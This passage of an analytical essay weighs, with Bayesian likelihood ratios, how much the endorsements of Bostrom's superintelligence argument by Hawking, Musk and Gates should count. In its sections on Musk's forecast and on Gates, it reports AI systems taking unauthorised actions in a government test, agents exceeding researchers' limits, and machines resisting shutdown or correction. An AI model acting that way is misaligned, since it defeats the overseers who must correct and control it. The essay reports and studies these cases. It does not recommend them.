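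People can also apply a familiar method to a problem it doesn't fit. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship held 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number. A physicist could make a subtler mistake of this kind by focusing on whether superintelligence is physically possible, since something can be possible and still be centuries away.

Ballantyne also doubts trespassers because they have no record of good judgement in the new field, and because general advice such as "consider other explanations" is hard to follow without the background knowledge to think of any. He adds that people who know little about a subject often can't tell how little they know. Hawking's or Musk's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how well he checked the argument.

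Other philosophers are more generous to outsiders. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have relevant skills more often than most philosophers have recognised. They think outsiders usually lack a sense of when to defer and to whom, which comes from long experience in a field. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) argues that some important discoveries depended on trespassers and that some trespassers are reliable sources of testimony. Those examples show that outsiders can be right, but not how often, because people remember the successful ones and forget most of the others.

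The two sides disagree less than they seem to about how to judge an endorsement. Ballantyne is mainly asking how confident a trespasser should be in his own opinion, whereas a bystander needs to know whether the trespasser's agreement is evidence at all. Someone who endorses every working argument and misses the fault in four out of five broken ones shouldn't be confident, but his endorsement is still weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Poor transfer of expertise is a good reason to treat Hawking as a weak checker, but not to ignore him.

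### An argument that no field owns

The charge of trespassing also assumes that someone else is an expert on the subject. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objected to Ballantyne's essay by asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That question is especially awkward for superintelligence, because the source argument relies on computer science for its forecasts, philosophy for its claims about goals, and economics and politics for its assumptions about how developers will behave. Much of this was outside Bostrom's own field too.

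Ballantyne calls these *hybridized questions*, meaning questions that call for evidence or skills from two or more fields. One example is what killed the dinosaurs, because the answer draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. He suspects that people must trespass into other fields to answer most important questions, and recommends that they never do it alone. A colleague from the other field can check whether an outsider's answer sounds right.

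Hawking met this recommendation in 2014 by co-writing an article with Russell, a leading AI researcher. Russell could have caught technical mistakes that the other three co-authors, all physicists, would have missed, which makes the article more credible than one Hawking wrote alone. But some of that credibility comes from Russell, so a reader who has already counted his opinion shouldn't count it again as Hawking's. Russell was also more worried than many AI researchers, and Ballantyne admits that an outsider may not know whether an expert colleague is typical of the field.

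Hawking's Reddit answers also avoid some trespassing because much of what he wrote is conditional. Ballantyne allows experts to make claims of the form "if another field shows this, then that follows". Hawking wrote, for example, that if machines become better than people at designing AI, an intelligence explosion may follow. He left open when that might happen, which was the part he was least equipped to judge.

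### AI experts who did not know the argument

AI researchers know far more about the technology than any of the three men, but they may not be much better at checking the argument, because they may not know it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Respondents rated their familiarity with several technical terms, including "instrumental convergence", the thesis about self-preservation and resources.

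This is one of the main steps in Bostrom's argument, but 63 per cent of participants had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. The survey's abstract mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all. By contrast, every participant knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms. The few safety researchers in the sample knew AI safety terms better but were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts.

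Most participants were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. People can understand an idea without knowing its name, so the familiarity figures probably overstate how many participants had never considered this one. But someone who has only heard the term is unlikely to have read Bostrom's defence of the idea closely and looked for its weaknesses.

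Participants who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was only -0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but people who were already worried could just as easily have gone and read it. Of all participants, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

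Only about 10 per cent of the people Field contacted took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. If so, familiarity among AI experts generally would be lower than Field found. It was probably lower still in 2014, when Bostrom's book had just come out.

These results weaken the objection that Hawking, Musk and Gates were not AI researchers. An AI researcher who had never studied the argument could judge well how close human-level AI was, but not necessarily whether a machine with an arbitrary goal would resist being switched off. The same applies to researchers who agreed with Bostrom, since their job titles do not show that they had examined his reasoning.

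### What real checking would look like

The best evidence that a famous reader checked an argument is what he says about it, since neither fame nor a job title shows that he did. Almost anyone can call a book important after reading a summary, but it is much harder to name the step most likely to be wrong, identify a point on which the author is mistaken, or describe an objection that seemed strong and explain why it failed. A careful reader might also say what would change his mind, such as a convincing method for giving machines safe goals.

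Such details matter because they raise the chance that the endorser examined the argument. In the example of the brilliant reader, raising that chance from one in four to three in four roughly doubled the value of his endorsement, from a ratio of 1.3 to 2.5.

An outsider can misread these signs. *No trespassing! Abandoning the novice/expert problem* (2025) argues that the usual criteria for choosing experts are helpful, but that applying them in depth takes expertise. A novice may see that an endorser has named a supposed weak point but be unable to tell whether it is really weak, or whether he copied the criticism from a review. An outsider can also read too much into the absence of these signs, particularly in a tweet, which has no room for an objection and a reply.

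Musk is hard to rate above a weak checker. In his two tweets of August 2014, he named no weak step in the book's argument and no condition that would change his mind. By October he was using the book's technical vocabulary, so he had absorbed some of its ideas, but an uncritical admirer would have too. He was also worried about AI before the book came out, and people rarely search hard for flaws in a book that agrees with them. In a study by Field, participants read one of four short passages, three of which warned of danger from technology, and their opinions hardly moved, which hints that people hold their views on this subject firmly. Spending a few minutes on a passage is much less than reading a whole book, but the result makes it plausible that Musk's endorsement mostly reflected what he already thought.

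Hawking's Reddit answers contain better signs that he would catch a mistake. He restated the reasoning in his own words and used "probably" for the claim that an AI would develop a drive to survive. This suggests he understood the argument and knew parts of it were uncertain.

It is less clear that Hawking looked for flaws in the argument. One question in the session, which Tegmark reprinted, came from a teacher of AI who thought the media had exaggerated the danger. The teacher thought the real problem was that AI, like any complex code people don't fully understand, behaves unpredictably in unusual cases. Hawking could have compared this ordinary danger with the kind Bostrom describes. He answered that the risk was competence and not malice, and gave his example of the anthill. That corrects the idea of an evil machine, but it doesn't explain why a competent machine with the wrong goal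 is a bigger worry than unreliable code. His answers justify a ratio somewhere between the weak checker's and the strong checker's.

In 2015, Gates said much less that would help us judge whether he would catch a mistake. Emerj, a firm that analyses the AI industry, pointed out that his famous warning was one small remark in a long Reddit session. At Boao he recommended *Superintelligence* without naming a weak point or attaching a condition. In 2023 he mentioned disagreeing with parts of his reading on AI risk, but he did not say what he rejected in Bostrom's book.

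He later changed his mind and explained why. In 2023 he thought the future would be less grim than some people feared, but by August 2026 he was telling Axios that there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome". He told The New York Times that AI had improved far more than he expected, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was now in a meaningful sense better at coding than he was. He also complained that companies had ignored milestones they had once said would call for more caution, such as an AI escaping its creators' control.

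Gates was then judging a subject he knew well against expectations he had held beforehand, which is much closer to real checking than recommending a book. But his experience with coding is mostly evidence about whether machines can match human ability, and only slightly about what goals they would have. Most of the dangers Gates discusses at length in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), such as lost jobs, do not depend on those goals. According to Axios, he also wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, but there he gave a condition for backing a policy and did not say what evidence would make him less worried. What he noticed in 2026 also cannot show how carefully he had read *Superintelligence* before he recommended it in 2015.

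## Checking for private knowledge and interests

Even a careful reading of the source argument could show Hawking, Musk and Gates only whether it worked. Someone with evidence that Bostrom lacked could vouch for H directly, and in 2014 Musk claimed to have such evidence.

### Musk's deleted comment

In November 2014 the website Edge.org published "The Myth of AI", a conversation featuring the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. A comment by Musk appeared on the page and soon disappeared. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, he wrote that AI was advancing at a pace "close to exponential", and that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast. He was not referring to "narrow AI", which does one kind of task. He wrote that the "risk of something seriously dangerous happening is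 in the five year timeframe", or "10 years at most".

Copies of the comment differ slightly. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, which directs readers to a screenshot, has "artificial general intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and adds a sentence in which Musk says he had "never raised this issue until recent months". That claim is hard to reconcile with his lawyers' account of a heated argument with Larry Page in 2013, unless he meant raising it in public. The forecast is the same in both versions.

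Some members of an online forum suspected a hoax when they discussed the comment in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*. But a spokesperson told the news site Mashable that Musk had written it in an email and had not meant it for publication. This makes it better evidence of what he believed than his tweets, because he was not addressing millions of followers.

Musk could have learned at DeepMind how quickly the technology was moving, which is relevant to the forecasts in the source argument. He could not have watched an advanced machine pursue a harmful goal or escape control, because nobody had built one.

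Even on speed, Musk's advantage is doubtful. Google had bought DeepMind ten months earlier, so he was presumably no longer a shareholder. When a forum member asked what DeepMind was doing that might justify his estimate, another mentioned Neural Turing Machines, which give a neural network a memory it can write to and read from, and deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. DeepMind had published papers on both, so outsiders could judge them too. A member with technical training in AI thought that "massive hurdles" remained and that ten years would not be enough. Someone else guessed that Musk had been talking to Shane Legg of DeepMind, who also expected human-level AI unusually soon, in which case the forecast was partly Legg's.

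Musk's comment also said that the leading AI companies recognised the danger but believed they could control digital superintelligences and stop bad ones from escaping onto the internet. As an investor, he was well placed to hear this. His account would be valuable if the companies were hiding their concern, but Legg, at least, was open about his.

Musk may have taken his date from DeepMind and his belief in the danger from Bostrom. *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), a blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said Musk's and Hawking's remarks seemed "heavily informed" by Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A person can also accept an early date and reject the danger. One forum member expected his own team to build software that outperformed people by 2018, but called the fear of human-level AI pseudo-scientific.

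### How the forecast turned out

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence. In his example, an astronomer predicts an eclipse. A novice cannot check the calculation but can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. Musk's forecast seems to allow the same kind of check, with deadlines in November 2019 and November 2024.

Unlike "an eclipse", though, "something seriously dangerous" has no agreed meaning. The person who started the forum discussion pointed out that it could cover anything from the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, to a superintelligent machine turning the universe into paperclips. Another member would have counted widespread job losses. If events like those count, Musk was almost bound to be right whether or not he had learned anything at DeepMind, so he deserves no credit for it. If he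 meant a catastrophe that humans could not control, he was wrong at both deadlines.

The fairest interpretation is probably that developers would begin to lose control of AI systems in ways that could do great harm. That had not happened by 2019. By November 2024 hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, but the systems were still too weak to pose that kind of threat.

The evidence looks different in late 2026. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths'*, reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped training some unreleased models after its system Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused training twice in less than three months, the second time while it investigated AI agents that had exceeded limits set by its researchers. Neither company reported a catastrophe, but predicting in 2014 that leading laboratories would stop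 work for such reasons in 2026 would have been bold. Even the latest date in Musk's forecast was about two years too early.

He therefore did better than people who thought such problems were many decades away, but worse than his confidence implied. His near miss is also less impressive because other people who worried about AI had been naming early dates for years, and when enough people do that, one of them will eventually come close. According to the forum discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky said in 2002 that a few years earlier he had expected the decisive change between 2008 and 2015.

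Musk's later estimates are harder to check. In October 2024 he told a conference in Riyadh that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI going bad (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2024, *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*). The following year Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely AI was to annihilate humanity. He answered "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", and put it five to ten years away, according to The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*. That window was as long as the one he gave in 2014, but began about eleven years later.

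Musk gave the same range for annihilation within ten years as for AI going bad in some way at some time, though the first outcome is much narrower and should have a lower probability. This suggests that he was expressing general worry and had not calculated either figure. The range is not distinctive either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists similar estimates from Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, though it notes that people mean different things by "doom".

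The passage of time won't settle much either. If one forecaster gives annihilation by 2035 a 20 per cent chance and another gives it 2 per cent, they give survival 80 and 98 per cent. Survival would favour the second forecast by a ratio of only 0.98 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, and after an annihilation nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Musk nevertheless told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had always expected AI to be far smarter than humans and an existential risk, and that this was "turning out to be true". The progress of AI since 2014 supports what he said about intelligence, but people still disagree about how dangerous that intelligence is.

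### What Hawking and Gates could have known

Hawking claimed no inside knowledge, and his point that the laws of physics allow machines to outthink people relies on public science. He died in 2018, so nobody knows what he would have thought of the systems that later alarmed Gates.

In 2015 Gates still sat on Microsoft's board and could have asked to see its AI research, but he cited none of it when he explained his concern about superintelligence. He later told The New York Times, in the interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that technology had truly stunned him three times: when he saw a graphical user interface in 1980, when OpenAI's leaders came to his house in 2022 to demonstrate what became ChatGPT, and when he studied Claude Code in 2026. The 2022 demonstration is the clearest case of private access, because for a few months Gates knew something about AI that most people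 did not. Once ChatGPT was public, anyone could try it, and his astonishment added little to what they could see.

By 2026 he was also reporting private conversations. He said that people who understood the technology were "very worried" in private, but that executives told one another to keep quiet because they were trying to raise their next trillion dollars. He told Axios that he didn't really know anybody who wasn't concerned, and named the leaders of several large technology companies and AI laboratories.

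A reader of Bostrom's book would not have this information, and Gates is better placed to collect it than almost anyone. But it is second-hand, and he did not say whether these people feared job losses, biological weapons or machines beyond human control. Some of them have also spoken for themselves. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, notes that Gates endorsed recent essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Anyone who has counted those essays as evidence has already counted part of what Gates passes on. Goldman also warned that a whole field can share a bias, which makes agreement within it less reassuring. People who spend their lives building AI may all overestimate how powerful it will become.

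### How Gates changed his mind

Gates sounded calmer in his 2023 essay *The risks of AI are real but manageable* than in his Reddit answer eight years earlier. He said it was fair to ask what would happen if a future AI decided that it no longer needed humans and wanted to get rid of them. But he wrote that the best reason to think people could manage the risks was that "we have done it before". He argued that societies had adapted to earlier inventions by changing their laws, and that AI itself could help with many of the problems it caused.

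This is an argument from past success, and it is much stronger for fraud or fake videos than for H. People learned to make cars safer through trial and error, and cars can't resist being changed. If Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, a superintelligent machine might prevent a second attempt. Gates did not have to accept Bostrom's claim, but the history of other inventions does not show that it is wrong.

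Gates later abandoned much of the comparison. In December 2026 he wrote in *My open letter to Congress about AI* that it was "totally misleading" to expect AI to affect society as personal computers and the internet did, because AI is the first technology that can think like a human. He was discussing how fast and how deeply AI would change people's lives. But if AI differs from earlier inventions in that respect, their history is also a weaker reason to expect that people will keep AI under control.

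His statements between those dates do not move steadily towards H. In a review of *The Coming Wave*, a book by the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, he named three main risks, including the "control problem" of keeping advanced AI in line with human interests (BroBible's *Bill Gates Identifies The ‘Three Main Risks’* quotes the passage). According to Fortune (2026), his annual letter of January 2026 concentrated on the other two, disruption to jobs and bad actors. He returned to the control problem in a long essay that August. In *Guest essay*, an abridged version, Gates wrote that AI systems already sometimes act in ways their designers did not intend. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development* quotes a stronger warning, that more powerful models "could begin to act against our interests and we could lose control".

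A month later he told the interviewer Ezra Klein that AI had crossed two thresholds early in the year, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'The most dangerous thing'*. It could help a small group design a new pathogen, which had once taken the resources of a state, and it could power a crippling cyberattack. On cyberattacks, he pointed to models that were finding bugs in code people had been checking for more than 20 years. He called AI the most dangerous thing humans had ever gone near. But Osmonbekov reports that he considered misuse by bad actors the imminent risk and loss of control a longer-term one. He also thought AI could not yet seize computers and resist attempts to shut it down.

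Gates's alarm about AI has therefore grown far more than his alarm about H. Even mass murder by terrorists using AI would not make H true, since the AI would be doing what they asked. He expressed concern about loss of control in 2015 and stated in 2026 that it could happen. That change is real but much smaller than a headline about a billion deaths would suggest.

### Interests and track records

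Besides track records, Goldman advised novices to look at experts' interests and biases. A novice who cannot follow a technical argument may still see who profits from it. An interest weakens a statement as evidence if it makes the speaker more likely to say the same thing when it is false. For the same reason, a statement against the speaker's own interest deserves somewhat more weight.

Gates's financial interests would mostly discourage him from raising alarm about AI. He made his fortune from software, and he now wants to tax AI use and require companies to share safety evaluations with the government before they release their most advanced models. According to Gizmodo, he left Microsoft's board in 2020 and says that profits from his active technology investments go only to his foundation. He may have other motives, such as repairing his reputation. The New York Times noted that he spoke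 out as he was emerging from a period of scandal, including renewed attention to his contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He conceded that his wealth and his history at Microsoft might make him a flawed messenger.

Gates's best-known success as a forecaster was his 2015 talk warning that the world was not ready for a pandemic. Covid proved him right, which is a reason to take him seriously on biological threats, a subject he knows through his foundation's work. His record on AI is weaker. In 2015 he expected machine intelligence to become a concern in a few decades, and he has since said that its recent progress far surpassed his expectations. Gates expected trouble too late and Musk too early, which suggests that neither had private knowledge good enough to predict when it would come.

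Hawking had no AI company, so he had little to gain financially. He also gave no date, so he left no forecast to score. His interest was in the small institutes he advised and had praised in print, which is a much weaker motive than a stake in a company worth billions. Musk's interests are harder to judge, because he has spent large sums on both AI safety and AI itself.

### What a costly act can show

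Anyone can say that AI is dangerous, so people look for actions that an insincere person would avoid. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, which he probably wouldn't have done if he thought the danger was imaginary. The gift is evidence about what he believed, and it bears on H only through that belief.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Musk would come to believe H 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 40 per cent if it were false. If he believes H, he always warns of it. If he doesn't, he still warns of it 30 per cent of the time, to attract attention. He would make the gift 50 per cent of the time if he believed H and 5 per cent if he didn't, and he never makes it without also giving the warning.

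| What you know about Musk | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| He says he believes H | 0.72 | 0.58 | 1.24 |
| He says so and gives the money | 0.32 | 0.23 | 1.39 |
| He certainly believes H | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.50 |

The gift raises the ratio from 1.24 to 1.39. A greater sacrifice could raise it further, but never above 1.5 as long as his generosity depends only on what he believes, because even giving away everything he owned would show only that he was sincere. Raising that limit would require a reason to think he is a better judge of H.

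Musk's gift may not have been a painful one. One member of the forum suspected that an extra dollar was worth almost nothing to him, which would make it hard to test his beliefs with money at all. The same person proposed a bet in which Musk would receive $100 immediately, and would pay back a sum large enough to hurt a billionaire if nobody had built human-level AI within ten years. Musk would be paid first because winnings would be useless to him after a catastrophe. The forum member did not expect him to accept.

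The gift is some evidence of Musk's priorities, since he could have given the money to any cause. He may also have got something in return. The New York Times (2018) described a private gathering organised by the Future of Life Institute, which had received the gift. Musk was there with Bostrom, Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Such contacts could be valuable to someone with AI companies, though Musk made the gift before he had founded one.

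### Building what he warned about

Musk co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and launched a rival, xAI, in 2023. When he gave his estimate of 10 to 20 per cent in Riyadh, he was raising billions of dollars for xAI.

On an unfriendly reading, this conduct undercuts Musk's warnings. Few people who thought a technology had a one in five chance of killing everybody would pay to develop it faster. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but he later admitted that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree", as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. Signing a request that you expect everyone to refuse commits you to very little. If the others had agreed, the pause would have given a newcomer such as xAI time to catch up. Warnings can also be good for business, because telling investors that AI might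 end the world implies that it is immensely powerful. If, for these reasons, Musk would have issued the later warnings whether or not the warnings were true, their likelihood ratio is 1.

The same conduct fits a sincere belief that someone will build the technology anyway. In the earliest message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, sent in May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman wrote this, not Musk, but the two founded OpenAI together seven months later, and Musk's lawyers' account of his quarrel with Page would explain why he did not want to leave AI development to Google.

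Suppose Musk thought there was a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if he stayed out of AI. Suppose he also thought that a company he started would have a one in four chance of taking the lead, and that the risk would be only 12 per cent if it did, because he would be more careful. Starting the company would lower his overall estimate to 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 12 = 18 per cent, so his fear of AI would give him a reason to build it. But another competitor might also make everyone hurry. If that added 3 percentage points to the risk whoever was leading, the total would be 21 per cent, and staying out would have been safer.

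So with the same view of H, he could reasonably have decided either way, depending on how much he trusted himself and how much he thought he would speed up the race. People tend to overrate their own carefulness, particularly if doing so lets them run an exciting and profitable company. He could therefore deceive himself about the remedy even if he was entirely sincere about the danger.

Neuralink, Musk's project to link human brains with computers, is another remedy that is also a business. In 2017 he said its aim was to "avoid AI becoming other", according to Fortune. He may also be more willing to gamble than most people, in which case he can believe in a 20 per cent chance of disaster and carry on. In July 2025 he thought AI would "most likely" be good for humanity but wanted to be there to see it even if it was not, as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately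 proves bad for humanity*.

Musk had voiced his worry on television and in a private email before he founded either company, so a wish to promote them cannot explain why he first became concerned. That wish may well have influenced what he said after 2023, so the percentages he gave then deserve less weight than his early warnings. If all of his warnings turned out to be sales talk, a listener should return to the odds he gave H before Musk spoke, not to lower ones.

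## Correcting for selection and adding up the endorsements

The public heard from Hawking, Musk and Gates about AI because they were worried. A famous person who comes to believe that AI might destroy humanity has a strong reason to say so, and reporters have a strong reason to quote him. One who finds *Superintelligence* unconvincing and stops reading will probably never mention it. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the chance of hearing about a case depends on what the case shows. Someone who counts only the opinions that reach the public may find three endorsers even if the argument persuaded few of the people who encountered it.

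### Forty famous readers

Suppose 40 famous people judge the source argument independently. Each accepts it with probability 0.30 if it works and 0.25 if it does not, so one acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for S. If you picked three of them before knowing their opinions and all three accepted the argument, the combined ratio would be 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.73.

Newspapers don't pick people in advance. They quote whoever is alarmed, so their readers learn only that at least three of the 40 accepted. The probability of that is 1 minus the probability that nobody, one person or two people did. If the argument works, it is

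1 − (0.7⁴⁰ + 40 × 0.3 × 0.7³⁹ + 780 × 0.3² × 0.7³⁸) = 0.9999

where 780 is the number of possible pairs among 40 people. If the argument does not work, the same sum with 0.25 and 0.75 gives 0.9990. The ratio is about 1.001, which is no evidence worth mentioning. On average ten of the 40 would accept even a broken argument, so three alarmed celebrities were almost bound to turn up.

Now suppose a patient researcher tracks down all 40 and finds that 12 accepted the argument and 28 refused it. The ratio is then

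(0.30 ÷ 0.25)¹² × (0.70 ÷ 0.75)²⁸ = 8.92 × 0.145 = 1.29

The 12 acceptances alone would have made the odds of S nearly nine times higher, and the refusals cancel most of that.

| What you learn about the 40 | Likelihood ratio for S |
|---|---|
| Three people you chose in advance all accepted | 1.73 |
| At least three accepted | 1.001 |
| 14 accepted and 26 refused | 2.14 |
| 12 accepted and 28 refused | 1.29 |
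| 11 accepted and 29 refused | 1.00 |
| 10 accepted and 30 refused | 0.78 |

In the last row, ten famous people endorse the argument and the full count is still evidence against it.

Nobody has a full count for the AI warnings, but a rough estimate of how willing each side is to talk can partly replace one. Suppose half of those who accept the argument speak up, but only one in ten of those who reject it do. You hear six acceptances and three rejections, and 31 people say nothing. The nine who spoke give a ratio of 2.4 in favor of the argument. A silent person is more likely to have rejected it, so silence is slightly more probable if the argument is broken (0.80) than if it works (0.78). Over 31 people, that small difference compounds to a ratio of 0.46, which brings the total down to 1.1.

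The correction should be less severe for Gates than for Hawking and Musk. In January 2015 a Reddit user asked Gates directly about superintelligence. If he had answered that Musk was being silly, that would also have made headlines, so his opinion was likely to come out either way. However, Gates could choose which questions to answer, and he might have skipped this one if he had been unworried. Hawking and Musk volunteered their first warnings. If Hawking had declined to put his name to the 2014 article, or Musk had found Bostrom's book dull, probably nobody would have heard about it.

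### Famous people who said no

Some prominent people did reject the argument in public. John Searle, a philosopher of mind at Berkeley, reviewed *Superintelligence* in the 9 October 2014 issue of *The New York Review of Books*. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes his central claim that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle accepted that a computer can fly a plane or win at chess without being conscious. But he thought a malicious machine would be a danger only if its malice was real, and that real malice requires consciousness.

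Hibbard replied that the danger lies in what a machine does. A self-driving car can kill someone without an inner life, which is why Google put so much effort into making its cars safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that Searle and another critic, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, "scarcely intersect" with Bostrom's ideas. The institute was defending its own cause, but it was right about Searle, because Bostrom's machine needs only a badly chosen goal, not malice, to do harm.

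The test for endorsers also works for people who reject an argument. For Searle, it compares how likely he was to reject Bostrom's book if its argument worked with how likely he was to reject it if the argument failed. He had argued since 1980 that running a program is never enough to produce understanding, and he had reviewed books on consciousness for the same magazine in 2011 and 2013. He would probably have rejected the book in either case, so his rejection has a likelihood ratio close to 1. His reasons may still be good, but a reader has to assess them directly.

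The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has been the more persistent critic. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). In his view, people who predict an AI takeover assume that any intelligent being would want to dominate others, a desire he attributes to the way natural selection shaped some male primates. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes a later objection, that a system that turned people into paperclips because making paperclips was its only goal would be "artificially stupid". No technologically sophisticated society, he argued, would invent such a thing and give it power.

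Pinker's first point is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It does not address the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a machine would gather resources even without a desire to dominate. The philosopher Émile Torres made a broader complaint of this kind about Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, accusing him of quoting scholars out of context and attacking "a small village of straw men". If Pinker rejected a different argument from the one in Bostrom's book, his refusal is weak evidence about S. Pinker's second point is relevant to S, because the source argument requires someone to build the dangerous machine and let it act.

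Pinker's record on the progress of AI is poor. In September 2026, his *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) still called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". Alexander's reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), reviewed Pinker's earlier doubts. Alexander recalls that in 2022 they disagreed about whether larger models would stop failing at sums such as two trophies plus one. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". Later models did such sums easily, and by the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. This record is a good reason to discount Pinker's view of how capable machines will become, but a much weaker reason to discount his view of what goals they would have or whether their makers could control them.

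Dissenters repeat one another, just as endorsers do. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quoted Pinker's answer to Edge at length to support his case. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprinted a harsh passage by Pinker with the comment "my view is not far from his". Pinker, Shermer and the blog post should therefore not be counted as three separate dissents.

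### The combined estimate

The model of a fallible checker started with a probability of 30 per cent for S and 33.5 per cent for H, and a weak checker's endorsement multiplied the odds of S by 1.25. If Hawking, Musk and Gates are all weak checkers whose mistakes are independent, their endorsements together multiply those odds by 1.25³, or 1.95. This raises the probability of S to 45.6 per cent and that of H to 48.3 per cent.

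At the other extreme, the three men all miss the same flaws. You could then predict the second and third endorsements from the first, so by Barnett's reasoning they add nothing, and the probability of H rises no further than 38.1 per cent. This can happen even if the men didn't copy one another. Barnett gives the example of students who work separately but get the same problems wrong because their teacher explained some topics badly.

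Hawking, Musk and Gates may have shared such a blind spot. All three encountered versions of the same small literature, and each owed his career to exceptional intelligence, so all may have overrated what intelligence can achieve. Pinker accuses believers in AI doom of much the same error. He says they treat intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines.

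Nobody knows how far the three men's blind spots coincide, and it would be wrong to split the difference between 48.3 and 38.1. Let q be the probability that their verdicts stand or fall together. The probability that all three endorse the argument is then

- q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × 0.5³ if the argument works
- q × 0.4 + (1 − q) × 0.4³ if it does not

| Probability of a shared blind spot (q) | Combined ratio for S | P(H) afterwards |
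|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.95 | 48.3% |
| 20% | 1.52 | 42.5% |
| 50% | 1.35 | 39.8% |
| 100% | 1.25 | 38.1% |

Even a modest suspicion that the endorsers share a blind spot removes much of the gain from adding up their endorsements, because unanimity is itself a sign of one. Three weak checkers with a common blind spot all endorse an argument 40 per cent of the time if it is broken and 50 per cent if it works. Three independent checkers all endorse it only about 6 per cent of the time if it is broken and 12 or 13 per cent if it works. So when three people agree, a shared blind spot is the more likely explanation.

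These figures also assume that the three men were the only famous people who considered the argument. The next table drops that assumption but still assumes that their mistakes are independent. It shows what a newspaper reader should conclude from learning that at least three members of a larger group of weak checkers endorsed the argument.

| Famous people who considered the argument | Combined ratio for S | P(H) afterwards |
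|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.95 | 48.3% |
| 5 | 1.58 | 43.3% |
| 10 | 1.14 | 36.1% |
| 20 | 1.003 | 33.6% |

Selection also lowers the other extreme. If there are four circles of famous friends, each with its own shared blind spot, and reporters quote whichever circle becomes alarmed, the likelihood ratio for hearing from at least one alarmed circle is (1 − 0.5⁴) ÷ (1 − 0.6⁴), or 1.08. The probability of H then reaches only 35 per cent, instead of 38.1 per cent.

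Adding the dissenters has a similar effect. A weak checker rejects 50 per cent of working arguments and 60 per cent of broken ones, so a refusal has a ratio of 0.83. If Searle and Pinker were independent weak checkers, their two refusals would lower the most favourable estimate from 48.3 to 39.9 per cent. That probably overstates the reduction, since Searle's refusal was so predictable.

The starting figures are invented, but the size of the corrections is still informative. Gates had named Musk. Hawking and Musk both had ties to the institutes that promoted the argument, and the press had little interest in people who were not worried. Given this, 35 to 40 per cent seems more reasonable than a figure near 48. The three endorsements together then count for about as much as an endorsement from one weak checker whom you had chosen in advance, and possibly less.

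### Two later lists of names

Campaigners have since gathered far longer lists. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist.

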